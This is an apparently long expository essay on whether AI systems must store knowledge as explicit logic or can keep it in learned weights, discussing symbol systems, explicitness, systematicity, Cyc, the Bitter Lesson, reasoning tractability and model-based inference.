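# Must AI hold its knowledge as explicit logic, or can learned representations be translated on demand?

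## What logical knowledge and learned knowledge look like

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies the form in which machines store knowledge. In the field's first decades, many researchers wrote knowledge out by hand as statements in a formal language and gave the machine fixed rules for drawing conclusions from them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, built on this practice when they hypothesized in 1976 that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* that this hypothesis requires some physical parts of an intelligent system to act as symbols. The symbols must stand for things by convention (the word "dog" does not look like a dog) and be able to combine into larger ones, and thinking must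 consist in manipulating them.

The systems that now dominate the field were built differently. A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. It is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers come from training on vast amounts of writing. Its makers enter no list of facts, yet it can answer questions about geography, law or chemistry. Does such a system also need knowledge in logical form, meaning discrete statements in a formal language with fixed rules of inference? Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of them, debated the future of the field in Montréal in 2019, where Marcus argued for hybrid systems. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) warn that the argument can become vague when people frame it as neurons against symbols, and propose looking instead at how each kind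 of system represents a concept.

### One question, two ways of answering

The fact that Greg lives in Italy and the rule that whoever lives in Italy lives in Europe are both propositions, claims that can be true or false. "Greg vive in Italia" expresses the same proposition as "Greg lives in Italy", while the word "Italy" on its own doesn't express one. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a standard view that propositions are structures composed of concepts. The structure matters because the claim that Greg lives in Italy and the claim that he does not both contain the concepts Greg, Italy and living.

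A logical knowledge base holds the fact and the rule as two lines:

```
LivesIn(Greg, Italy)
For every x: if LivesIn(x, Italy), then LivesIn(x, Europe)
```

One common kind of program answers the question by working backwards. It looks for the line LivesIn(Greg, Europe) and finds none. It then looks for a rule whose conclusion has that shape, finds the second line, and puts Greg in the place of x. That leaves a smaller question, whether LivesIn(Greg, Italy) holds, and the first line settles it. The step from "if A, then B" together with "A" to "B" is an inference rule: a licence to pass from statements of one shape to a statement of another, whatever the statements are about. (The line about Italy and Europe is a rule only in the everyday sense. It makes a claim about the world and could be false.)

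This procedure doesn't depend on what Italy is. If "Glorp" replaced "Italy" throughout, the same derivation would still work for Greg and for anyone else whose address is in the store. If the first line were deleted, the derivation would fail. Some systems would then return "no", because they treat anything they cannot derive as false, and others would return "unknown".

A language model receives both the fact and the question as text, such as "Greg lives in Italy. Does Greg live in Europe?" The program cuts the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position from the vectors at that position and the ones before it, so the vector at "Europe" can include information from "Greg" and "Italy". The basic operation is simple. If a unit with weights 0.5 and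 −0.3 receives the numbers 2 and 1, it adds 2 × 0.5 to 1 × (−0.3), gets 0.7, and passes that through a simple fixed function.

The 0.5 and the −0.3 are weights, which were fixed by training and stay the same for every text. The 2, the 1 and the 0.7 are activations, which depend on the text. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and if training has gone well, "Yes" is by far the most probable. The program never searches for a line about Italy, because it has no such line. Unlike a derivation, which either exists or does not, its answer is a matter of degree, and a clumsier wording of the same question may lower the probability of "Yes".

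The two systems also represent Italy differently. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb call a representation localist when each concept has its own identifier, as Italy has in the two lines above, and distributed when a vector of continuous values denotes the concept. Suppose that in a toy network of three units Italy is (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) and Spain is (0.8, 0.3, 0.7). No single unit stands for Italy, and all three also help represent other things. Because the two vectors are close together, the weights will produce similar outputs for both countries. This lets the network apply to Spain something it learned about Italy, but it can also make the network confuse the two. A logical store does neither, because nothing follows about Spain until somebody writes a line about it.

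The boundary is not absolute. Neural networks can also be localist, as d'Avila Garcez and Lamb note. A distributed system still needs some way to distinguish "Greg teaches Maria" from "Maria teaches Greg", such as separate vectors for roles and their fillers.

### Active and stored knowledge

The model got the fact about Greg from the text, so it held that fact in its activations. The text doesn't say that Italy is in Europe, so whatever served as the rule about Italy must have come from the weights. Chalmers makes a similar distinction for attitudes such as belief. He believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep, and this standing belief differs from a judgement that is active at a given moment. He suggests that in a neural network, weights would encode standing attitudes and activations would encode active ones.

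When a new conversation starts, the model no longer has the information about Greg, but it still has the link between Italy and Europe. Had Greg been a famous expatriate, the training text might have mentioned his home many times, and the model could have answered without help from the prompt. If he then moved to Canada, the outdated fact would remain in the weights, and nobody could find a single line to delete. Products that seem to remember their users often save notes as ordinary text and add them to later prompts instead of relying on the weights.

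A logical system also has stored and active parts. Its two lines are stored on disk, and the smaller question about Italy exists only while the query runs. So whether something is stored or active does not determine whether it is logical or learned.

The correct answer shows only that the model did something equivalent to applying the rule to Greg. Its weights may encode one general rule that holds for every x, or thousands of narrower associations between Italian things and European things that happen to give the same result here.

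### What "explicit" can mean

People who want knowledge in logical form often say they want it to be explicit. "Explicit" can mean that a statement is written down, or that the system can recover it with little computation. Some people extend the word to any statement the system could in principle derive.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit from implicit representation in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983), and Spitzer explains and extends his scheme. For Dennett, a representation is explicit when it is physically present in a system that can interpret and use it, as with the line LivesIn(Greg, Italy). A proposition is implicit when the explicit ones logically imply it, as with LivesIn(Greg, Europe) before anyone asks about it.

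A store of logical statements can imply a fact that a program has no practical way to derive. The two prime factors of a suitably chosen 600-digit number follow from the number and the rules of arithmetic, yet no known method would find them in reasonable time on existing computers. A program can also fail to derive an easy consequence. With its standard search order, the logic programming language Prolog can loop forever on a rule as simple as "x is a neighbour of y if y is a neighbour of x", even though the answer follows from another line in the store.

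Dennett has a further category, tacit representation, for knowledge that no statement in the system expresses or implies. A pocket calculator returns 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up the answer or consulting a rule of addition, because engineers built its circuits to conform to arithmetic. Spitzer points out that if the engineers had used a lookup table, its entries would count as explicit. She thinks that neural networks also fit the tacit category.

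Spitzer uses a test from the philosopher Fred Dretske to explain why a calculator's circuit represents arithmetic when a planet follows Kepler's laws without representing them. Under this test, a state represents something only if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. The circuit has that function by design, while the planet has no such function. Dretske lets functions arise from learning as well as from design, so the weights of a trained network can plausibly pass. The test does not settle the harder question of which propositions those weights represent.

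*When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) shifted attention from where information is located to how much computation it takes to extract. The less computation a given user needs, the more explicit the representation. By that measure, the numeral "5" represents the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does.

How much work it takes to retrieve a piece of knowledge depends on who is using it. A language model can retrieve the link between Italy and Europe in one pass through a fixed number of layers, but for an engineer who opens the file of weights, the same link is about as far from explicit as information can get. Both can easily use the two-line knowledge base. Two people who disagree over whether a network's knowledge is explicit may have different users in mind.

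Philosophers have not settled on one of these senses. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes a position between the structural and process views, keeping a structural requirement but making explicitness a matter of degree. The disagreement applies directly to neural networks, because the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie based a theory of consciousness on the distinction between explicit activation vectors and inexplicit weight vectors. *What, exactly, is explicitness?* (1999) objects that nobody can tell which representations are explicit without appealing to process. The objection looks right for Greg, because the vector computed at the word "Greg" is a row of numbers, and whether it makes his country available depends on what the later layers can do with it.

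### Three things called translation

"Translating" a learned system's knowledge can refer to three activities, which have little in common except that they all produce statements.

A model can express its learned knowledge in words. When asked why Greg lives in Europe, it may write that Greg lives in Italy and Italy is in Europe. The model generates this explanation with the same kind of arithmetic that produced the "Yes". The explanation can be true and still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

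An outside tool can decode the model's internal states instead. A researcher might collect the activations at a person's name in thousands of sentences about where people live, and train a probe, a small separate model, to predict the country from them. If the probe returns "Italy" for Greg, that information was recoverable from the activations, whatever the model would have written. Other tools extract symbolic descriptions from a whole trained network, which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare to running a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into something a programmer can read.

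Formalisation is different again, because it describes a problem rather than the model. A user writes, "Greg has a flat in Milan. Does he live in Europe?" A language model rewrites this in a formal language and passes it to a solver, a program that derives conclusions from formal statements by fixed rules. Suppose the model writes LivesIn(Greg, Milan) and adds that Milan is in Europe. The solver will prove that Greg lives in Europe, and every step of the proof will be valid, but having a flat in Milan doesn't mean he lives there. The model introduced the error when it rewrote the question, and the solver has no way to catch it.

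Evidence about one of these activities is easily mistaken for evidence about another. For example, a model's skill at formalising word problems is not evidence that a probe can read its activations, nor is a probe's reliability at reading countries evidence that the model's own explanations are honest.

### A logical store and a logical tool

The same Prolog program can serve as a knowledge base or as a tool that a system calls, depending on where the knowledge is kept between questions. In a knowledge base, the logical statements persist and the system's answers depend on them. When Greg moves to Canada, somebody edits one line, and the system can no longer derive that he lives in Europe. A tool receives statements written for the occasion, works out what follows from them and returns the result, and it need not keep anything afterwards. It has no line about Greg to edit, because between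 questions that knowledge is in the model's weights or the user's message.

Mixed cases are fairly common. A language model that queries a database of formal facts uses a store, but as an external tool, like a calculator. A folder of saved notes in English is also a store, but its contents aren't written in formal logic.

Logic can also shape a network during training. Logic Tensor Networks, a method that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb discuss, put logical statements into the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and treat truth as a number between 0 and 1. In Jan Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic, "if A, then B" has the value min(1, 1 − a + b), where a and b are the values of A and B. A network that assigns 0.9 to "Greg lives in Italy" and 0.4 to "Greg lives in Europe" therefore satisfies "if Greg lives in Italy, then he lives in Europe" only to degree 0.5. Training with such a penalty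 would adjust the weights to narrow the gap. The rule would then have shaped the weights, but the network need not use a written copy of it in its own calculations, though Logic Tensor Networks still use a separate symbolic part to prove theorems.

Some researchers think a capable AI system needs to reason from a separate store of exact logical statements. Others think its knowledge can stay in its learned weights and activations, with no logical copy. A third group would leave knowledge in learned form and translate the relevant part into logic only when a question requires it.

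## The case for a separate logical store

The idea of a separate logical store is almost as old as AI. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) described the advice taker, a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do. In his example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has sentences stating that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that people can walk within a home and drive within a county. It deduces that the person should walk to the car and drive to the airport. If the car is away for repairs, someone can tell the program so without rewriting it.

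McCarthy and Minsky described the advice taker as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A declarative sentence makes a claim instead of giving an order, so the machine has to work out what to do about it. Vaishak Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI* restates the two advantages McCarthy saw: outsiders can read what the system holds, and they can improve its behaviour by making statements to it.

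When McCarthy presented the paper, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needed as premises. Later projects had to deal with this problem.

McCarthy had proposed a way to build a program, while the physical symbol system hypothesis is a claim about every intelligent system. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon required such a system not only to combine symbols into expressions but also to create, modify and destroy those expressions by its own processes. They also specified that an expression stays the same until something explicitly changes it. They called physical symbol systems necessary for general intelligence, meaning that any generally intelligent system "will prove upon analysis" to be one. They compared this hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and accepted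 that their hypothesis could turn out to be false.

The hypothesis supports a logical store less strongly than people often assume. Researchers might find symbols inside a trained network that has no separate store. The expressions also needn't be logical statements, since a list of instructions would qualify.

Brian Cantwell Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, formulated an assumption that comes much closer, the knowledge representation hypothesis. Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, quotes it in two versions. On the second version, any intelligent machine will contain structures that outside observers naturally read as a propositional account of what the machine knows, and that help to cause, through their form alone, the behaviour that shows this knowledge. The manual for a tax program meets only the readability condition,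 because the program would run just as well without it. A calculator's circuit meets only the causal condition. The two lines about Greg and Italy meet both.

### One rule for unlimited cases

In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, Walid Saba, a current defender of symbolic AI, compares two robots working out 3 × (5 + 2). One has learned from many examples and looks for a similar one among them. The other has a definition of addition (to add m to n, add 1 to n, m times) and a definition of multiplication as repeated addition. It adds 5 and 2 to get 7, then adds three 7s to get 21. Its definitions hold for all m and n, so it can also multiply numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, and it can show why its answer is right.

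In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn applied the point to inference in general. They pointed out that "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" contains "Mary went to the store" as a part. A machine with the rule "from 'A and B', infer B" can draw the conclusion for any two sentences by responding only to their shape. The neural networks of the time would have had to learn the same step from correlations in their training data.

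This argument assumes that the subject follows a rule someone can state, and that the machine can tell which cases the rule covers. Arithmetic meets these conditions about as well as any subject. Geography is harder. The rule "whoever lives in France lives in Europe" is false for people in French Guiana, which is part of France but lies in South America. Someone can add an exception, but rules about everyday matters usually need another.

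Belle and Marcus (2026), who defend explicit logic, concede in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that almost no application has a complete formalisation, that it is hard to assert statements as categorically true, and that purely logical systems cope badly with images and sound. On uncertainty, Belle replies that logic has long had room for more than true and false. If statements have degrees of truth, "A and B" can take the smaller of the two values, so 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.4. In probabilistic logic, a store can contain both a plain fact and the claim that one event is more probable than another. These extensions make logic less brittle, but somebody still has to supply the numbers, and Belle and Marcus admit that work on probabilistic logic largely glossed over where those numbers would come from.

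The best reply to Saba is that learning from examples needn't produce a lookup table. A network that has seen enough sums might learn a procedure for adding, because a procedure takes less space than a list of answers. Saba denies that this can happen and writes that neural networks will "never" manage high-level reasoning. In his demonstrations, GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, failed a sliding-tile puzzle. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and the failure of particular models can't show that no neural network will ever manage such reasoning.

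Fodor and Pylyshyn argued more carefully that a conventional computer can do longer sums with the same program if given more memory, whereas adding units to a network changes the network itself. That was a fair objection to networks whose weights were their only memory. But a language model can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, so its working memory grows with the text while its weights stay fixed. It can handle only a limited length of text, but any real computer's memory is limited too.

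### Whoever can think "John loves Mary"

Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't want their case to depend on people having unlimited abilities, which their opponents could deny. They relied more on a regularity they called systematicity. For example, people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". The same is true of sentences with two names, such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

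Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that thoughts have parts, and that thinking depends on how those parts fit together. If both thoughts consist of the same parts (John, Mary and loving) in different arrangements, we would expect someone who can think one to be able to think the other. If each thought were a single state without parts, there would be no reason for the two abilities to go together. A tourist can memorize from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that the same holds for animals, since it would be strange to find one that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn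 to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

Fodor and Pylyshyn found that if a network had one feature for "John as lover" and another for "Mary as loved", nothing would connect "John as lover" to "John as loved". The network would also need an enormous number of such features. Even then, it couldn't distinguish the belief that John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally from the belief that Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary.

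Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that the argument wrongly assumes that connectionists, the researchers who model the mind with neural networks, do without structured representations. Several of them had tried to build such representations into networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists models by Jordan Pollack, Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers and others, and adds that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. This is partly because of the challenge itself, which *Systematicity redux* sets out as a dilemma. A network that can't explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, but one that explains it by implementing a language of thought, an inner code with sentence-like structure, offers no alternative to the language of thought theory.

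This dilemma matters a great deal to a psychologist who wants to know which theory of the mind is right, and much less to an engineer. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbolic system. If training produced such a network, it would have all the structure they ask for, and it wouldn't need a separate store. Their argument is a good reason to want representations with parts that can recombine, but it doesn't settle whether those representations should be in the network or in a separate store. Only experiments can show whether trained networks already have them.

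### Corrections and derivations

McCarthy's hope that people could improve a system by telling it things suggests a more practical argument for a logical store, that editing one fact also updates the conclusions derived from it. When Greg moves to Canada, his company only has to change his address in the store. The next query about his continent returns North America, and rules that use his country to determine time zones or holidays also give new results. Experiments are needed to determine whether people can reliably edit single facts in a network's weights.

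The correction is clean only if the fact is stored in one place. If the system had earlier worked out that Greg needs an Italian tax form and saved that conclusion, it will remain after he moves unless the system also recorded what it depended on. People also have to know which line is wrong. When three premises logically imply a false conclusion, at least one of them must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

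A more basic reply is that a file of notes in English can also be changed one line at a time, and a language model that reads "Greg has moved to Canada" can draw the consequences itself. It may miss some of them or confuse the note with an older fact in its weights, whereas a working inference engine applies its rules to the new line every time. So the ease of changing one line is a strong reason to keep changeable facts outside the weights, but a weaker reason to write them in logic.

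Gary Marcus and Doug Lenat, a computer scientist who spent most of his career on a logical store, put most weight on the record that a derivation leaves. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), they argue that even a long chain of reasoning can be trustworthy when every step is visible and the source of each piece of knowledge is recorded. An auditor who asks why the company thinks Greg lives in Europe would see two lines, one from a staff form and one from an atlas. If the form were six years old, she would know to check it for a mistake.

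That works if the derivation is short enough to read, its terms mean what the reader thinks they mean, and the system really acts on the conclusion. A valid derivation can still start from a false premise, as in the case of the man with a flat in Milan. A language model can also produce a derivation without a permanent store, by writing down premises for a single question and passing them to a solver, which returns the same kind of proof. But no named person will have checked those premises before the question came up. The need for premises checked in advance is probably the best argument for a curated store where an organisation has to answer for its sources, as in medicine or law. Safety guarantees may also need such premises, but they raise difficulties of their own.

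### Cyc, the longest trial

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas and continued it for the rest of his life at his own company, Cycorp. He wanted to write down common sense, the knowledge that authors leave out of encyclopedias because every reader already has it, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once or that dead people stay dead. Cycorp's staff wrote such statements in a formal language, largely by hand. By the company's count, the store grew to tens of millions of statements and took well over a thousand person-years of work.

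Cyc's engineers then faced Bar-Hillel's question in practice. The more a formal language can express, the longer a program may have to search for a derivation. Lenat and Marcus explain that most symbolic systems avoid this problem by using a fast but limited language, such as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between pairs of things. A link from Greg to Italy fits easily into a graph, but a sentence such as "Maria thinks that Greg will move if his firm closes its Milan office" doesn't. Cyc uses higher-order logic, in which statements can be about relations and properties as well as individual things. A general search for proofs in such a logic can run indefinitely.

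Cyc's engineers solved this by separating the form in which the system states its knowledge from the forms it uses for reasoning. Cyc can keep the expressive version of a statement alongside others suited to particular kinds of problem, and a large collection of specialised reasoners works on those other versions. Lenat and Marcus claim that Cyc can therefore reason in higher-order logic in real time. If so, its speed comes more from decades of engineering, much of it specific to particular kinds of question, than from any general method of deduction.

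It is hard to judge from outside whether all this paid off. Cycorp stayed in business for decades by working for companies and government agencies, which suggests that some customers found the system useful. But it published little that other researchers could test. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as "lukewarm" and suggests that Cyc's closed nature may be to blame. This assessment comes from sympathizers, who share Lenat and Marcus's view that language models are untrustworthy and brittle.

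Cyc showed that people can build a logical store on this scale and use it. It didn't become generally intelligent, and after so much time and labour, critics can reasonably count that against the approach. This failure doesn't refute Newell and Simon, who claimed only that a symbol system of sufficient size could be organized to show general intelligence. A defender can always answer that Cyc was too small or badly organized. Because no single project can refute the claim, it isn't much use as a guide to what to build.

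Lenat had stopped presenting Cyc as a complete route to AI by the time he wrote with Marcus, shortly before his death in 2023. They propose a hybrid in which language models contribute breadth and fluency, and a system like Cyc contributes exact reasoning from curated knowledge.

### Do coding agents vindicate the view?

In 2026 Marcus saw vindication in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and looks at the results until the job is done. After Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus described a 3,167-line file at its centre in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He says the file is largely one big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a loop that runs by fixed rules. He argues that Anthropic wrote this part as conventional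 code because a language model alone is too erratic, and that the product is better because it is neurosymbolic (a combination of neural networks and symbolic methods), not because of scale.

He is right that Claude Code is more than a neural network, but he doesn't give the comparison needed to support his explanation of its success. One could run the same model in a much simpler loop, and an older model in Anthropic's loop, and see which change reduces performance more. Counting the branches in a file doesn't show this, and web browsers and payroll programs also have many branches.

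The branches in the control code are also imperative, in McCarthy and Minsky's sense. "If the user presses Escape, stop" is an order and can't be true or false, unlike "if someone lives in Italy, they live in Europe". The code clearly meets the causal part of Smith's hypothesis, since it helps to cause the agent's behaviour, but hardly anybody would read it as an account of what the agent knows about the world. Deleting it would stop the agent from working, but what the model had learned about Python or Italy would still be in its weights.

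The programs the agent calls make a better case for symbolic methods. A compiler accepts or rejects code by fixed rules, and a test gives a definite result. Both resemble a logical solver, though Belle and Marcus leave open whether connecting a model to a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic in the same sense as connecting it to a SAT solver, which checks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold together. They do call a separate logical solver "unavoidable", arguing that language models struggle with slight variations of familiar problems, while a logical inference stays valid whatever names one puts into it. Even if they are right, the model needs the solver only as a tool, since it could write new premises for each problem and keep none of them.

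Some of Marcus's other examples are closer to a separate logical store. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language with a large library of theorems that remains available from one problem to the next. The library meets both of Smith's conditions, but it holds mathematics, where theorems have no exceptions like French Guiana.

Marcus calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess" and writes that the steps in his programme towards explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world are still to come. Evidence for a logical store would have to come from those steps. A fair test would compare how well two agents do with the same model, tools and information, when one has the information as a lasting set of formal statements and the other has it in plain English.

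## The case for leaving knowledge in learned representations

Researchers who would leave knowledge in a network's weights and activations mostly agree that an intelligent machine must be able to use symbols, but they don't think engineers have to build that ability in. In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Browning, a philosopher of AI, and LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, reduce the dispute to whether people have to hard-code the manipulation of symbols or a machine can learn it. They attribute to Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, the view that the goal is symbol-using behaviour in the world, and that a machine needn't manipulate symbols internally to produce it.

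In the tradition that Browning and LeCun describe as empiricist, people invented symbols such as words and maps to coordinate with each other, and mental arithmetic derives from written arithmetic. A network trained on what people write could then learn algebra much as it learns French. Browning and LeCun admitted that the systems of the day did this unreliably. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle, or a squirrel in a harness. Marcus takes such mistakes as evidence that the program does not grasp the sentence's logical structure and never will. Browning and LeCun consider them a hurdle, and point out that critics had written off neural networks several times before.

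Browning and LeCun's objection to adding a logical module is partly technical. A network can learn because a slight change in a weight slightly changes the error, so the training procedure can work out which way to move the weight. Suppose a module takes the network's score for "Greg lives in Italy" and treats anything above 0.5 as true. If Greg does live in Italy, raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 is an improvement, but it doesn't change the module's answer, so the training procedure can't detect it. Browning and LeCun think that forcing all reasoning through such a module would be an "unnecessary and unmotivated bottleneck". Logic Tensor Networks are one way around the problem, because they use truth values between 0 and 1. Browning and LeCun don't want anyone to stop working on hybrids, but they note that researchers have tried them since the 1980s with no great success.

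The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the use of hand-built symbols in AI as early as 1965, in a RAND Corporation memo called *Alchemy and AI*. He argued that people reason step by step mainly when a problem is hard or unfamiliar. The rest of the time they respond without considering alternatives, as when they recognise a face or find the right thing to say. He thought nobody could put the background that makes this possible into formal rules. Many AI researchers ridiculed him. He wasn't recommending neural networks, and he later expressed doubts about them too.

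### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argues from what has worked in AI, whereas Dreyfus argued from how people think. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He draws on four episodes in the history of AI. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, except that the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks then replaced much of the remaining human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers gave up hand-designed features such as edges and cylinders.

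Sutton sees the same pattern in all four. Building in human knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, which benefits methods that can use more of it. He names two such methods, search and learning. He also thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the means of discovering them.

The history is somewhat less clear-cut than he suggests. The makers of the 1997 chess program built a good deal of chess knowledge into how it scored positions. Goel, a former editor of *AI Magazine*, points out that designers of image networks also supply prior knowledge, for example that an object remains the same object when it shifts across the picture. Goel also notes that AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, combined its networks with tree search, a symbolic method.

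Sutton can accept most of this, since he credits search and allows that vision systems have a few built-in assumptions. But it limits what his lesson can show. The lesson is about whether people or the machine should supply the knowledge, and has little bearing on what form the knowledge should take. It counts against Cyc because people typed in the statements, but a program that searched for logical statements on its own and kept the ones that predicted well would follow his advice as faithfully as a neural network does.

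### The tortoise's regress

A much older argument does concern form. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* is about a proof in geometry, but its argument works just as well with Greg. The tortoise accepts (A) that Greg lives in Italy and (B) that whoever lives in Italy lives in Europe, but doesn't see why he must accept (Z) that Greg lives in Europe. Achilles tells him that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise writes this down as a further premise, C, but still doesn't see why he must accept Z. Achilles then needs another premise, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and after that another. The tortoise never gets to Z, however many premises he accepts, because he treats every rule of inference as another premise.

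Like the tortoise, a logical store derives nothing on its own. A program has to act on its statements, producing a new one when it finds two of the right form. Engineers can write the program's rules down as statements too, but then a second program has to act on those. Eventually some circuit must simply behave in a certain way, which Dennett called tacit representation. So no system can hold everything it knows how to do as statements.

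Defenders of logical stores can easily accept this because the know-how that Carroll's argument requires is tiny. For ordinary logic, essentially one inference rule, called resolution, is enough. Engineers can build it once and keep everything else as statements.

Dreyfus, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, gave a stronger version of the regress argument, which concerns how to apply a rule to a case. Does a man with a flat in Milan live in Italy? One rule might say that people live where they have their main home, and another that a main home is where someone spends most nights. A sailor who spends most nights at sea then needs a third rule, and each new rule contains words that need interpreting. Eventually the system has to recognise a case without consulting a rule. Such recognition is varied and hard to program by hand, but neural networks are good at it. The argument shows that a logical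 store needs something like perception to connect its rules to cases, but leaves open how much of the rest of the system should be learned.

### The price of exact answers

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, asked how much computation it takes to find out whether a statement follows from a knowledge base. They returned to the question in *Expressiveness and tractability in knowledge representation and reasoning* (1987). Their example is a robot that must know whether it is raining, or where its umbrella is, before it can act. If the robot calls a theorem prover that gets stuck on a logically difficult detail, the robot stands still until a person intervenes.

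This can happen with any theorem prover. In first-order logic, the language with "for every x" that the rule about Italy uses, no program can decide for every store and every question whether the answer follows. Without "for every" and "there is", a program can always decide by trying every combination of true and false, but the number of combinations doubles with each new statement. In an example from Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides (2005), a store with thirty pieces of either/or knowledge can require checking about a billion cases. Computer scientists call this problem co-NP-complete, and they strongly believe that no method avoids such rapid growth in the worst case.

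Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, showed that a small addition to a language can bring on the explosion. They studied a small language for describing kinds of things, such as "a person whose children are all doctors", and asked when everything that fits one description must also fit another. For the basic language, they found a method whose running time grows only with the square of the length of the descriptions. They then added a single construction that picks out some of a person's children, such as the sons or the rich ones, and the problem became co-NP-complete. For example, if someone fits the description "a person whose children are all rich, and whose rich children are all doctors", then all of that person's children are doctors. A program has to combine the two conditions to find this out, and longer descriptions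 can require a great many such combinations. Other additions, including one for "at least two grandchildren", did not make the problem intractable. Brachman and Levesque call the sudden jump a "computational cliff" and warn designers not to trust their intuitions about where it lies.

Levesque and Brachman concede that these are worst cases and that a theorem prover may do well on most questions, but they reply that nobody could say what an average question looks like, so nobody could promise the robot an answer in time. Doyle and Patil thought this the wrong standard. They argued that if designers remove every construction with a bad worst case, the remaining language is too weak for general use, and that people should judge a reasoning service by its overall usefulness. Later experience partly supports them, since modern solvers often handle industrial problems with huge numbers of variables.

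Neural networks don't escape the trade-off, which applies to every system that reasons automatically and correctly. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text, so it must get some hard questions wrong unless it writes out a very long chain of steps. A theorem prover takes more time instead. Accepting some errors to save time is probably reasonable for the robot with the umbrella, but it isn't for someone checking that a reactor valve can't stick.

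### Answering from examples

Roni Khardon and Dan Roth found a case in which changing the form of the knowledge avoids the heavy computation without introducing errors. In *Reasoning with Models* (1994), they replace the formula with a list of situations that the formula permits. A program tests whether a statement follows by checking whether it holds in every situation on the list. Listing all the permitted situations would make the test exact, but the list would usually be far too long. Khardon and Roth show that a short list is often enough for an exact test if the questions are of the right kind.

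With names in place of their variables, one of their examples goes like this. Four friends meet in the evenings. Ann, Ben or Cleo always comes. Ann, Ben or Dev always comes. And if Ann, Ben and Dev all come, Cleo comes too. There are 16 possible combinations of guests, and the rules permit 12 of them. Khardon and Roth's method keeps only seven:

```
Ann             Ann, Ben        Ann, Ben, Cleo, Dev
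Ben             Ann, Dev
Cleo, Dev       Ben, Dev
```

If Ben and Cleo both stay away, does Dev always come? The program finds the evening when Ann is alone and correctly answers no. If Ann and Cleo both come, does Ben always come? The program answers yes, because none of the seven evenings has Ann and Cleo there without Ben. This is wrong, because the rules permit such an evening.

The difference comes from how the method picks the seven. It starts from two forbidden evenings, one when nobody comes and one when everybody except Cleo comes. For each, it keeps a permitted evening if no other permitted evening differs from the starting one in only some of the same guests. A question is safe if the claim it tests is false on one of the two starting evenings. For example, the claim that Ben, Cleo or Dev always comes is false when nobody comes. If it also fails on some permitted evening, all three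 are away then. The list includes either that evening or one attended by only some of the same guests, so it must include an evening when all three are away. The claim about Ann, Cleo and Ben is true on both starting evenings, so the list can miss a failure. Adding the evening when only Ann and Cleo come corrects the answer.

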